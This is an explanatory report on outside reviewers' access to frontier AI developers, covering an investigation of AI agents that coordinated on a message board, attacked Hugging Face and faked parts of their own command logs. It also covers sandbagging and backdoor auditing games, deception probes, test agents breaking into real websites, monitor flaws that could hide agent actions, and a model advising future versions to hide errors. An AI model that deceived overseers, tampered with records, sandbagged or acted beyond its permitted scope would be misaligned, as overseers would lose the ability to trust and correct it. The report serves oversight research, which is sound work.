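The first six questions closely resembled ones METR had proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. It also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the quality of the company's own investigation and repairs. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, but by its own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise its infrastructure after July 13.

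These were sensible questions for a first inquiry into what the agents did. But the inquiry could not establish whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack or whether its fixes would prevent another.

#### Two days become six

The investigators first planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of July 29 to the evening of July 31. They started with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and a partial reconstruction of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI gave them about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. In their first report, they said they could not draw confident conclusions, partly because they didn't know how complete the data was.

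On August 3, the reviewers sent OpenAI a proposal for broader datasets. They also offered to continue with the data they had, provided they could state its limits clearly. OpenAI chose the second option because collecting everything would take substantially more time, and invited the reviewers back for August 5 and 6.

During the second visit, the reviewers tested whether the roughly 285 transcripts were enough. They drew 100 random messages from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. Of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack, they could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI later found three more, then repeated the exercise with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity.

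OpenAI had assembled the original set by searching for signs of the intrusion, including mentions of Hugging Face and the weaknesses the agents exploited. Although reasonable for finding the attack, this method was poorly suited to finding the days of cooperation that led up to it, because agents were often writing about other things then.

OpenAI then collected the rest with a simple search for the name of the message board. On the third visit, on August 15 and 16, it provided the 1,196 transcripts it had found. Some were already in the earlier set, and the combined total was about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages at random. They traced 93 to the exact action that had written them and believed that agents in their set were responsible for six of the other seven, which left one unexplained. One failure in n random draws raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the set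 could plausibly have been missing the agents that wrote up to about 5% of the messages.

The fuller transcripts changed the findings. The investigators learned only on the third visit that agents had successfully faked parts of their own records. They also discovered that "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the board, was the name of an agent that helped to organise hundreds of others. They had thought it was a stage in a joint project. If they had published after two days, OpenAI could truthfully have said that outsiders had investigated, but readers would have had a much poorer account of how the agents worked together.

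#### What they could not examine

The investigators could not query the main model, an experimental system that OpenAI called its "highly-persistent internal model." It accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This may well have been the safest decision, but it ruled out experiments. The investigators could read an agent's stated reason for joining the attack, but they could not test whether the model would do the same thing again in a similar situation without encouragement from other agents.

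In July, shortly before the investigation, METR listed the access a thorough inquiry would need. According to The Decoder, the list included running every model involved, reading complete transcripts, interviewing staff and searching the training data. The investigators eventually got nearly complete transcripts and spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.

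OpenAI also attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. But agents had faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts, either by running a different command from the one shown or by replacing the output. All the fakes the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise, but they could not rule out better ones. Resets of the agents' computing environment had also erased the record of some activity. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board during the incident.

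Even complete logs can be unreliable evidence if the AI system under investigation can write to them. A developer's attestation that it removed nothing from the logs does not cover changes the system made.

#### The reading load

The message board held more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read nearly 3,900 a day. In a ten-hour day, that would have allowed about nine seconds per item and left no time for interviews, experiments or writing. Many messages were dense strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context, and some files were long.

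The transcripts were a far larger problem. Many ran to several million tokens. Even if they averaged only one million, or roughly 750,000 words, reading 1,300 of them once at 250 words a minute would take about 65,000 hours. Three people reading ten hours a day would need almost six years.

The investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided about $400,000 worth of free use of the model and raised the rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. The agents searched all the transcripts for twelve kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. For three of the twelve, including teamwork and evasion of security checks, the investigators say they didn't have time to read or use much of the analysis from the final search.

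The agents' analysis was often unreliable. One agent missed a large amount of data when making a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception missed the faked command results. The later search found 96 transcripts containing them but missed others the investigators knew about. According to Mother Jones, Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

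GPT-5.6 Sol, which analyzed the transcripts, had also supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding description, and the model's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

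The investigators had little choice about using AI, since they could have read almost none of the transcripts themselves. So although they had access to "all the transcripts", they saw most of them only through a model's account. Unlike a reader of the developer's summary, though, they could write the model's instructions, compare one search with another and open the original when something looked odd.

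#### Redactions and the next invitation

OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the scope and terms of their work in general, but it could redact any other nonpublic information. Their private report quoted the agents' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 quotations, so the investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model, and the investigators acknowledge this gap in the report. According to a statement on the cover, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions apart from what the report notes.

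OpenAI's feedback covered more than confidential details, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after receiving it. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and they say this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive conclusions.

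The reviewers disclosed that a wish to be invited back partly shaped their report's emphasis. That was honest, and few reviewers in any field would do it. It should also change how people read the report. There is little reason to doubt the main findings, because they concern events that OpenAI was itself describing in public. But readers have no earlier draft to show how the emphasis changed. METR's paired reviews of Anthropic's risk report at least let readers compare the developer's text with an earlier draft.

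### When a summary is the better choice

Developers have good reasons to withhold some evidence, and the clearest is privacy. The Hugging Face transcripts came from test runs, but a reviewer checking whether a filter works on the public product may need real conversations, in which people discuss their health, employers and families. Most of those people never agreed to let an outside organisation read their conversations. A count of failures by type may answer the reviewer's question without exposing anyone.

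Security is also a good reason to withhold details. OpenAI published only a summary of its internal report on GPT-5's safeguards for this reason, and even a trusted reviewer's copy could be stolen. In August 2026, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier that year. Attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and later someone systematically probed METR's public infrastructure. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information.

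According to Reuters, which cites unnamed people familiar with the talks, developers also fear that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. In August, OpenAI addressed this by keeping most of the material on its premises and bringing the investigators to it. This is less convenient than sending out copies, but it protects the evidence better and makes security a weaker argument for offering only a summary.

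Volume is a different problem, since a reviewer may be unable to use everything even if the developer gladly provides it. A good summary helps the reviewer decide where to look, but relying on it is risky if the reviewer can't check it against the raw evidence. A developer could reduce that risk with little effort by giving the reviewer a complete list of runs and letting the reviewer choose 300 at random to read on site. Staff could first remove names and other personal details and mark every gap. If the reviewer found nothing wrong, this would still only put a 1% upper bound on the rate of problems, but the developer would not have chosen the runs used to calculate it.

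## Model versions reviewers may test, and what deeper access adds

Transcripts record what a model did in the tests someone chose to run. To learn what it would do in other tests, a reviewer has to test the model directly. The findings then depend on which version the developer provides and how much of the model's internal workings the reviewer can see.

### Black, grey and white boxes

With black-box access, a reviewer can send the model prompts and read its responses. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the calculation behind a response, or the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the reviewer examine the whole model, including its weights (the billions of numbers set during training) and its activations (the intermediate values it computes while processing a prompt).

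Grey-box access can save a great deal of sampling. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability before picking one. A black-box reviewer sees only the pick, and by the 3/n rule would need about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing a dangerous answer that the model gives once in 1,000. A reviewer who can read the probabilities can calculate the chance of that answer directly:

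log P(answer) = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ,

where pᵢ is the probability the model gives to the answer's i-th token, given everything before it. The calculation covers only the exact wording the reviewer supplies, so it can't replace sampling altogether.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats the three depths as cumulative and adds a separate category, "outside-the-box" access, for material such as source code, training data and internal test results. It describes all access beyond black-box as highly limited in practice.

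In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue against relying on black-box tests. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert summarise the argument in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), a report for the British defence think tank RUSI. A reviewer can try only a limited number of prompts, and the choice of prompts reflects the reviewer's own assumptions. Without knowing how the model is built, the reviewer may also misjudge why it answered as it did. Casper and colleagues conclude that a rigorous audit may need both white-box and outside-the-box access.

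A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. If the trigger is a string of 20 random letters, there are about 2 × 10²⁸ possibilities, and no reviewer will find it by guessing. A reviewer who can only prompt the model therefore has practically no way to test a developer's claim that nobody has planted such a trigger. White-box access makes a search possible, but the search may still fail.

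### Which version the reviewer tests

Readers can't tell from the depth of access which version of the model a reviewer had. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts safeguard-free models, earlier checkpoints and visible chain of thought as black-box access, because the reviewer still only sends prompts and reads text. So "black-box" can describe a test of the public chatbot or of a model that refuses nothing and shows its reasoning, and many threat models depend on that difference.

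Reviewers need a version without safeguards to test the claim that a model lacks the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, because a refusal doesn't show what the model knows. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) lists refusals among the hazards that can distort a score, and recommends that reports state how many samples they compromised. OpenAI gave cybersecurity and biology testers versions of GPT-5 with and without safeguards. The gap between the two scores shows how much the safeguards contribute. OpenAI also invited specialists to work through their own start-to-finish biological scenarios on a model without safeguards and judge how much it would help an expert or a novice. By default, though, OpenAI offers models meant for the public, and gives deeper access where the evaluation requires it.

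Seeing a model's chain of thought helps reviewers judge whether it behaved well for reassuring reasons. Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 a test in which the model learned that high scores might lead OpenAI to block its release or train abilities out of it. According to OpenAI, the model still answered almost everything correctly, which suggested that it wasn't sandbagging. But in 52% of those samples, its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test, against none in the comparison runs. A reviewer who saw only the answers would have missed this reason to doubt the good result.

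By fine-tuning a model, reviewers can test the claim that a little extra training would not bring out a dangerous ability. This matters most when outsiders can retrain the model themselves, as with gpt-oss. Fine-tuning can also reveal ability that a model is holding back, as an experiment described below shows.

Earlier checkpoints are copies of the model saved during training. Comparing them would show whether the model's bad behaviour fell as it got better at recognising tests, which a reviewer can't learn from the finished model. If the two changes happened together, the fall might only mean that the model had learned to behave well when it recognised a test, not that training had made it safer, as a developer may claim. Reviewers also need the finished model, since Charnock and colleagues warn that it may change significantly in the last weeks before release.

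Some threat models don't involve a release. A company might claim that the AI agents it uses for its own research would not sabotage that research. Tests of a public product can't check this claim if the agents run on a more capable internal model. METR had access to such models for its Frontier Risk Report, but the Hugging Face investigators could not query the one behind most of the attack. A review tied to product launches would miss these models while they stayed internal.

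### Three access levels and the EU's code

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI are asked to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code has no practical definition of the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and match each to one of the standards the Code uses to explain it.

| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Prompts and answers, with safeguard-free versions, checkpoints, chain of thought and the option to switch filters off | Also fine-tuning on the reviewer's data, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Also all activations, training towards a goal the reviewer defines, and the filters themselves |
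| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, brief statements about internal tests, and how well the filters perform | Also detailed test methods and settings for tools and sampling | Also a detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and transcripts |
| When it might suit | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or release decisions that depend on the result |
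| Standard in the Code | "Best practice" | "The state of the art" | "More innovative" processes |

All three levels assume at least 20 business days, and AL3 assumes more.

Even AL1 is fairly demanding, since testing only the public version would not meet it. Charnock and colleagues infer this minimum partly from what the Code says about monitoring after release, when it calls for outsiders to have access to the least restricted versions of a model, with their chains of thought. They reason that the same access before release would carry similar risks and costs, so it should be expected then too. That seems sensible, but a developer could read the Code differently, and they acknowledge that it leaves room for disagreement.

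AL2 consists mostly of kinds of access that at least one developer had already given someone, such as token probabilities or fine-tuning on custom data. Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it now without significant security risk. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model. OpenAI's November pilot with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, may be changing that.

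Shared labels would help only if everyone used them the same way. Hurel and colleagues use the same three access levels as Charnock and colleagues, but place the raw chain of thought and the system prompt in AL2 rather than AL1. A contract that promised "AL1 access" would therefore leave open whether the reviewer could read the model's reasoning, so reviewers would do better to list what they received.

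Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access does not appear to substitute for another. A backdoor may remain very hard to find by prompting even if the developer hands over the full training dataset. They do accept some trade-offs, such as using token probabilities to partly make up for a short review by reducing the number of samples it needs. Researchers can measure how much one resource makes up for another.

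### Trading access for data and computing power

Goyal and colleagues measured this with a simulated auditor, varying its access, data and computing power. Access (ℓ) ranged from the model's output alone to more and more of its internal layers. Data (n) was the number of queries. Computing power (p) was the size of the auditor's probe, a small neural network that learns from labelled examples to answer the audit question.

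They trained probes at each combination of the three and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p). Combinations with the same P are interchangeable. If an auditor with little access and many queries scores as well as one with more access and fewer queries, a developer could in principle offer either arrangement.

The value of access depended heavily on the question. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups:

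Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers for this task. With reasonably large probes, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is unsurprising because Δ is calculated entirely from outputs, so an auditor who has enough of them doesn't need to see inside the model.

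Another task was to detect when a developer cheated, which it sometimes did by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random manipulated response as more suspicious than a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Given only the model's prediction, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries or parameters it had. Each useful extra level of access added between 0.05 and 0.08, bringing the average to roughly 0.7. More data helped only once the auditor could see more than the prediction.

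The lie-detection task used four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe with 3,000 transcripts but no internal layers scored 0.90, while one with only 100 transcripts and a single internal layer scored 0.92. With both the layer and the 3,000 transcripts, the probe scored 0.98. Nearly all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output, and deeper layers added 0.01 or less each, on average. So extra data made up for most of the missing access but usually not all of it, except with Mistral's model, where it could make up for all of it.

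These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on, where the system prompt told the model to deceive. On other kinds, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with the most data and full access. On lies in which a model under pressure gave an answer it normally wouldn't, the probes for two of the models did no better than chance. Extra training data often made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse.

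That drop is probably the most important result for reviews of frontier models. A reviewer worried about a model that deceives its developer has no set of confirmed examples to train a probe on, and a probe trained on substitutes may fail to detect the real deception.

The classifiers are a much weaker guide. Each takes five numbers as input and, going by its layer sizes, has fewer than 900 adjustable values. They illustrate well that some questions concern only outputs, while others can't be answered from outputs at all. A reviewer checking how often the public product refuses dangerous requests should probably ask for more queries before asking for activations. But the exact trade-offs between resources won't carry over to a frontier model, and none of the three tasks involved finding out what a model is able to do, which is the central question in a review of weapons or cyber risk.

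Some evidence from frontier systems suggests that computing power affects test results. The UK AI Security Institute raised the token budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million, and OpenAI reports that performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. A reviewer with complete access but a small token budget could still have badly underestimated the model.

### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one team trains a model with a secret property and another team tries to discover it. Researchers therefore know the right answer, which they don't in a real review. Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Goyal and colleagues report that a team with the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective, while a team limited to ordinary outside access didn't. Because the successful team had both the weights and the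 training data, the result supports deeper access in general but doesn't show which part of it mattered.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the task harder by including models that were not sandbagging, which the auditors could wrongly accuse. The researchers came from the UK AI Security Institute, the nonprofit FAR.AI and Anthropic. Their red team produced five models from the same 70-billion-parameter open-weight model. Two performed worse on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three performed normally, but the red team gave them odd quirks, such as overusing double negatives, to make them look suspicious.

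The auditors, or blue team, first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine activations, but they could not train the models. They classified one of the five models correctly, missed one sandbagger and wrongly flagged the three that were not sandbagging. Their probes indicated deception in one sandbagger, but the planted habits also caused false positives.

They then had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers from a stronger model. Fine-tuning exposed the sandbagger they had missed, and they finished with two out of five, the same score they would have got by accusing every model.

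In the experiment, fine-tuning on a single correct demonstration of the test brought both sandbaggers back to full performance. It sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging too, which made it a poor way to detect sandbagging. But a reviewer of a risk report mainly wants to know what the model can do at its best, and for that, one good demonstration and permission to train the model may be more useful than many hours of prompting.

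However, the demonstration had to come from the task being tested. Training the model on other tasks, or only training it not to refuse, did not work. In a test of weapon-related laboratory work, someone would have to write a correct and possibly hazardous answer, and the developer would have to let the reviewer train the model on it.

Frontier reviews could be easier or harder than this game. The red team trained its models directly to underperform, so the blue team had no revealing chain of thought to read, whereas a real model might reveal its strategy in its reasoning. But password-locked models may also be easier to restore to full performance than a model that underperforms because of its own goals. Taylor and colleagues had one blue team and ten models, including those from a practice round, which they say is too few to estimate detection rates.

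### Theft and copying

Deeper access also gives outsiders more to steal. The worst loss would be the weights, because whoever has them can run the model anywhere, train away its safeguards and pass it on, and the developer can't recall the copies. Hurel and colleagues cite a case similar to outside review. In February 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

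A developer may be able to copy a model without its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and black-box access is enough to collect them. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with large numbers of automated queries. Refusing white-box access therefore doesn't eliminate the risk of copying, and granting grey-box instead of black-box access increases it. Charnock and colleagues cite research showing that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture.

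Models without safeguards carry a different risk, since a dishonest evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's password, could use one to plan a cyberattack. Reviewers who work for several developers may also accidentally pass know-how from one to another. Every precaution against these risks takes up the time of staff who may have little experience setting it up.

These are good reasons for caution, even though there are few documented cases of reviewers causing harm. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical and that not all of their examples come from third-party evaluations. Companies rarely disclose such incidents, so the small number of known cases is only mildly reassuring.

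### Tests that reached the internet

In the summer of 2026, several tests by outside reviewers affected real systems. OpenAI (2026) describes two of them. In one, the UK AI Security Institute started a cyber test on July 25 with the cyber filters switched off to measure the models' underlying ability. It gave the agents internet access to match the conditions of a real attacker. The agents were supposed to attack only a simulated network, but some used real outside services. The institute identified 19 such events, two involving OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involving another developer's models. Its monitoring caught the activity on July 28, and staff contained it within about an hour.

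The other case involved Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risk. Irregular had meant to keep the test offline, but a configuration mistake connected it to the internet. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) reports a similar accident that Meta disclosed in August, in which a Meta model hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured a test.

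These incidents considerably strengthen the developers' case. A capable cyber model tested without its filters can harm people who have no part in the test, and in two of the three cases the outside tester's own setup failed. A developer could reasonably refuse to give such a model to an organisation that can't show it can contain the model.

The incidents don't show that such tests should stay inside the companies, though, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment. Better isolation would have prevented the accidents at Irregular and Meta's tester. The institute's case is harder because internet access was part of what made its test realistic. OpenAI notes that the institute had not told the agents how they could use the open internet, and the institute considers this a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but monitoring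 and a way to stop the test quickly seem safer to rely on.

OpenAI responded by announcing a review of its terms for outside testing. The review would cover how to identify high-risk tests, when to allow internet access or reduced safeguards, and what isolation, monitoring, stopping conditions and incident reporting to expect. The announcement listed these topics but set no final rules. The firmer requirements OpenAI has described apply to its own research. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused some runs that could execute code or reach the internet, and it now requires stronger isolation for code that models write.

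### Matching protection to access

RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of security failure. It is meant to replace general worries about access with specific ones. Hurel and colleagues developed it with a group that included AI developers, evaluators and security specialists, with support from Google. A high rating means an attack would be significantly harder without that access, a medium rating means the access meaningfully helps, and a low rating means it contributes only indirectly. The table shows part of the matrix, with a dash where the matrix gives no rating.

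| What the reviewer can do | Theft of the model | Rebuilding it from know-how | Tampering with it | Getting round its safeguards | Accidental leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read outputs | Medium | Low | – | High | Low |
| Read weights and activations | High | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| Change the model, including by fine-tuning | Medium | – | High | High | Medium |
| See training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High |
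| See test data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, since they rest on expert judgement and published cases. The ratings don't estimate how likely a reviewer is to cause any of these failures. A high rating shows where protection matters most if the developer grants that access.

Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model, including by fine-tuning, the riskiest kind of access. Charnock and colleagues put fine-tuning in AL2, which they think is unlikely to pose significant risks. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because tampering is dangerous mainly when other people use the altered model, and a developer can avoid that by giving the reviewer a separate copy and deleting it afterwards. The reviewer could still misuse that copy, so the developer would also have to control what leaves the test environment.

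Developers can allow many deep tests without handing over the model. A reviewer can send a probe or other analysis to the developer's servers through a restricted interface and receive only the results. For lie detection, Goyal and colleagues' findings suggest that activations from one layer might provide most of the benefit, and these are a much smaller request than the weights. If a test needs the weights, the reviewer can work on the developer's premises or in a secure enclave, a protected computing environment that limits what anyone can see or copy. Charnock and colleagues caution that such privacy tools still need to become more efficient and easier to run at this scale.

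Ordinary security measures cover much of the rest. Hurel and colleagues recommend vetting reviewers and checking their security before access begins, limiting each account to what the test requires, and having passwords expire automatically when the work ends. They make developer and reviewer jointly responsible for most of the procedural and contractual measures.

They recommend that developers examine the pattern of a reviewer's queries, which is a sensible way to notice distillation. But the developer can also see from the queries what the reviewer is testing, and could use them, even unintentionally, to train a model that does well on those questions. For some GPT-5 tests, OpenAI agreed to retain no data, which protects the reviewer's questions but makes distillation harder for the developer to spot. As a possible compromise, security staff who take no part in training could hold the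 query logs and delete them once the review is over.

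## Working inside the company: systems, staff and internal messages

A reviewer with full access to a model can learn a great deal about it, but many claims in a risk report are about the company. The developer may claim that it monitors its own AI agents, that staff followed up odd results, or that nobody at the company knows a better way to prompt the model. The evidence for such claims is mostly in code, chat messages and people's memories, which a reviewer can rarely reach from outside.

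### What documents leave out

Reviewers working inside a company can find flaws that are missing from its documents because the safeguard's designers don't know about them. In March 2026, a METR employee reported on three weeks spent attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. According to METR's *Updates*, the exercise uncovered several new vulnerabilities. METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI from July 21 to August 11 for a similar exercise. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the two had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. One flaw they found could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex agents bypass security restrictions and act with all of their users' permissions.

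OpenAI required the two researchers to be accompanied on site and to keep the devices it issued them on the premises. Those restrictions evidently didn't stop them from finding serious problems. The bigger weakness was that the researchers were no longer there to test the fixes. OpenAI has since told them that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they have not verified this.

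Risk reports also omit work that staff started and abandoned. Suppose engineers try five ways of getting a model to do a dangerous task. Four give low scores, and the fifth keeps crashing but gives much higher scores when it runs. The engineers may drop it for sound technical reasons and report, truthfully, that the model scored low on every completed test. A document reviewer won't know to ask about the fifth method. A reviewer with access to shared folders might come across it, or an engineer might mention it in conversation.

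Written accounts can also easily leave out disagreement among staff. When METR reviewed Anthropic's staff survey, it had only summaries of the company's follow-up conversations with five employees. An embedded reviewer could ask those five what had changed their minds. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that employees "help you find your blind spots".

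Casual remarks from staff are weak evidence on their own. People exaggerate and misremember, and a reviewer who eats with them every day may start giving them the benefit of the doubt. The remarks are most useful as leads, which the reviewer can then check against the code or logs.

### Anthropic's three tiers

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of its own risk assessment teams. Anthropic staff are allowed to share information with the six as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado para auditar sus propios* (2026). UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that the company is encouraging staff to do so. This encouragement probably matters, since employees who are allowed to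 talk to an outsider may still think it safer not to.

Customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture remain off limits. These exclusions have obvious justifications, but they may also cover evidence METR needs. Without customer data, METR may be unable to read the logs that show how a filter handles real requests. Lawyers often become involved after a serious incident, so privilege could prevent METR from seeing some of the frankest accounts of what went wrong.

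The exclusion of architecture is more surprising, because METR had used information about architecture for its Frontier Risk Report to check whether models could reason at length without writing anything down. Anthropic can presumably still answer a narrow question like that, but METR would then be relying on Anthropic's answer rather than checking for itself.

METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system that Anthropic is still building. As Reuters describes it, evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the second get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access, with similar publication rights. SecureBio is in the first tier, and Anthropic says it will consider giving it more access after its current review.

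According to Infobae, Anthropic has also said that evaluators of the most advanced models need the expertise to notice when a test has failed (for instance because the model is only pretending to be aligned), financial and operational independence, access that includes training and safeguards, and freedom to publish. The first tier doesn't meet that standard, because SecureBio can't publish without permission. It makes more sense as a trial period than as a finished form of oversight.

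Anthropic also uses the term "embedded evaluation" for its partnership with Accenture's Faculty, which will assess, among other things, whether Claude models behave as intended. But Anthropic describes this partnership, like all its evaluator partnerships except METR's, as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights than METR has. Anthropic is also in early talks with Hugging Face.

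### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 start from particular questions, and assessors get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz and Mother Jones quote the terms at some length. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* gives more detail on Apollo's access, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Transluce's task. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

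| Agreement | What the reviewers examine | Systems and evidence | Contact with staff | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Internal tools roughly equal to those of the risk teams, for six people | Staff may talk to METR as they would to a colleague | No customer data, privileged information or model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about models working against their developers | Relevant code, data, training records and checkpoints, for six people over four months | Employees OpenAI selects, though Apollo can suggest names | Agreed claims, models and periods |
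| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, and monitoring records | None specified | One training run, with "agreed" access and resources |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models and safety documents | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Only what OpenAI approves in advance |
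| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Internal models and systems, using Goodfire's own tools | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers | Few public details |

Apollo's agreement is the most specific. Its team will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' control, whether strong tests bring out such behaviour, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Much of the assessment depends on the last question, because a clean record in tests and daily use is weak evidence if a model could subvert its controls without leaving readable signs. These questions are practical for OpenAI, which, according to UA.News, found that GPT-5.6 Sol had left instructions during training advising its future versions to hide errors from users.

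Apollo will see the results of training runs, along with the model's available reasoning and the reward for each result. This is strong evidence on the first claim, because Apollo can look for subversive behaviour and check whether it received a high reward. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no mandate to examine how training had produced the agents' behaviour, so Apollo's terms are clearly better on this point.

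OpenAI may still withhold material if providing it is technically infeasible, poses a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has agreed not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable. The promise is useful, but outsiders will struggle to tell if OpenAI breaks it, because unfavourable facts about training are often trade secrets too.

Within its one training run, METR can set its own priorities and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. OpenAI and METR have also provisionally agreed to follow the summer's exercise with another assessment of OpenAI's monitoring. Transluce has the narrower job of examining OpenAI's post-training alignment tests for omissions and possible improvements.

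Goodfire will help monitor and debug training runs, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, although he is glad OpenAI is getting the help. In the Frontier Model Forum's terms, the work is closer to supplementation than to confirmation. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down such an offer shows some independence, but the offer also shows how close the two businesses are.

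Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (which some outlets still call xAI) promised some form of independent evaluation in the White House Accord, but none appears to have announced an agreement to embed evaluators by late November. Google and Meta took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report, but METR had no people working inside either company.

### What METR says reviewers need

METR's July proposal for investigating serious incidents covered more than the questions OpenAI later agreed to for the Hugging Face attack. Investigators would also look for the cause, by asking whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with it.

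That is why METR's list of access included the training data. Investigators can run an AI classifier over it to estimate how often something similar happened in training. The Decoder reports that METR suggests seeking stronger evidence about the cause through ablation experiments, which remove part of the training data to see how the resulting behaviour changes. METR accepts that narrower inquiries may have to come first to get basic facts out quickly.

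In October, METR made proposals for assessments that would be carried out without waiting for an incident. It asked developers to allow private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access, according to Reuters. The alignment assessments it proposed are meant to work out the worst that a developer's agents might plausibly do. METR says reviewers running experiments would ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. This includes the training code and the company's simulation tools, as Mother Jones notes.

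Anthropic's terms come close to this, except that they exclude architecture. But an employee's access may not be enough for everything METR proposed in July. Retraining a frontier model without part of its training data could take more computing power than most employees can order, so a reviewer would need a computing budget as well as access to the systems.

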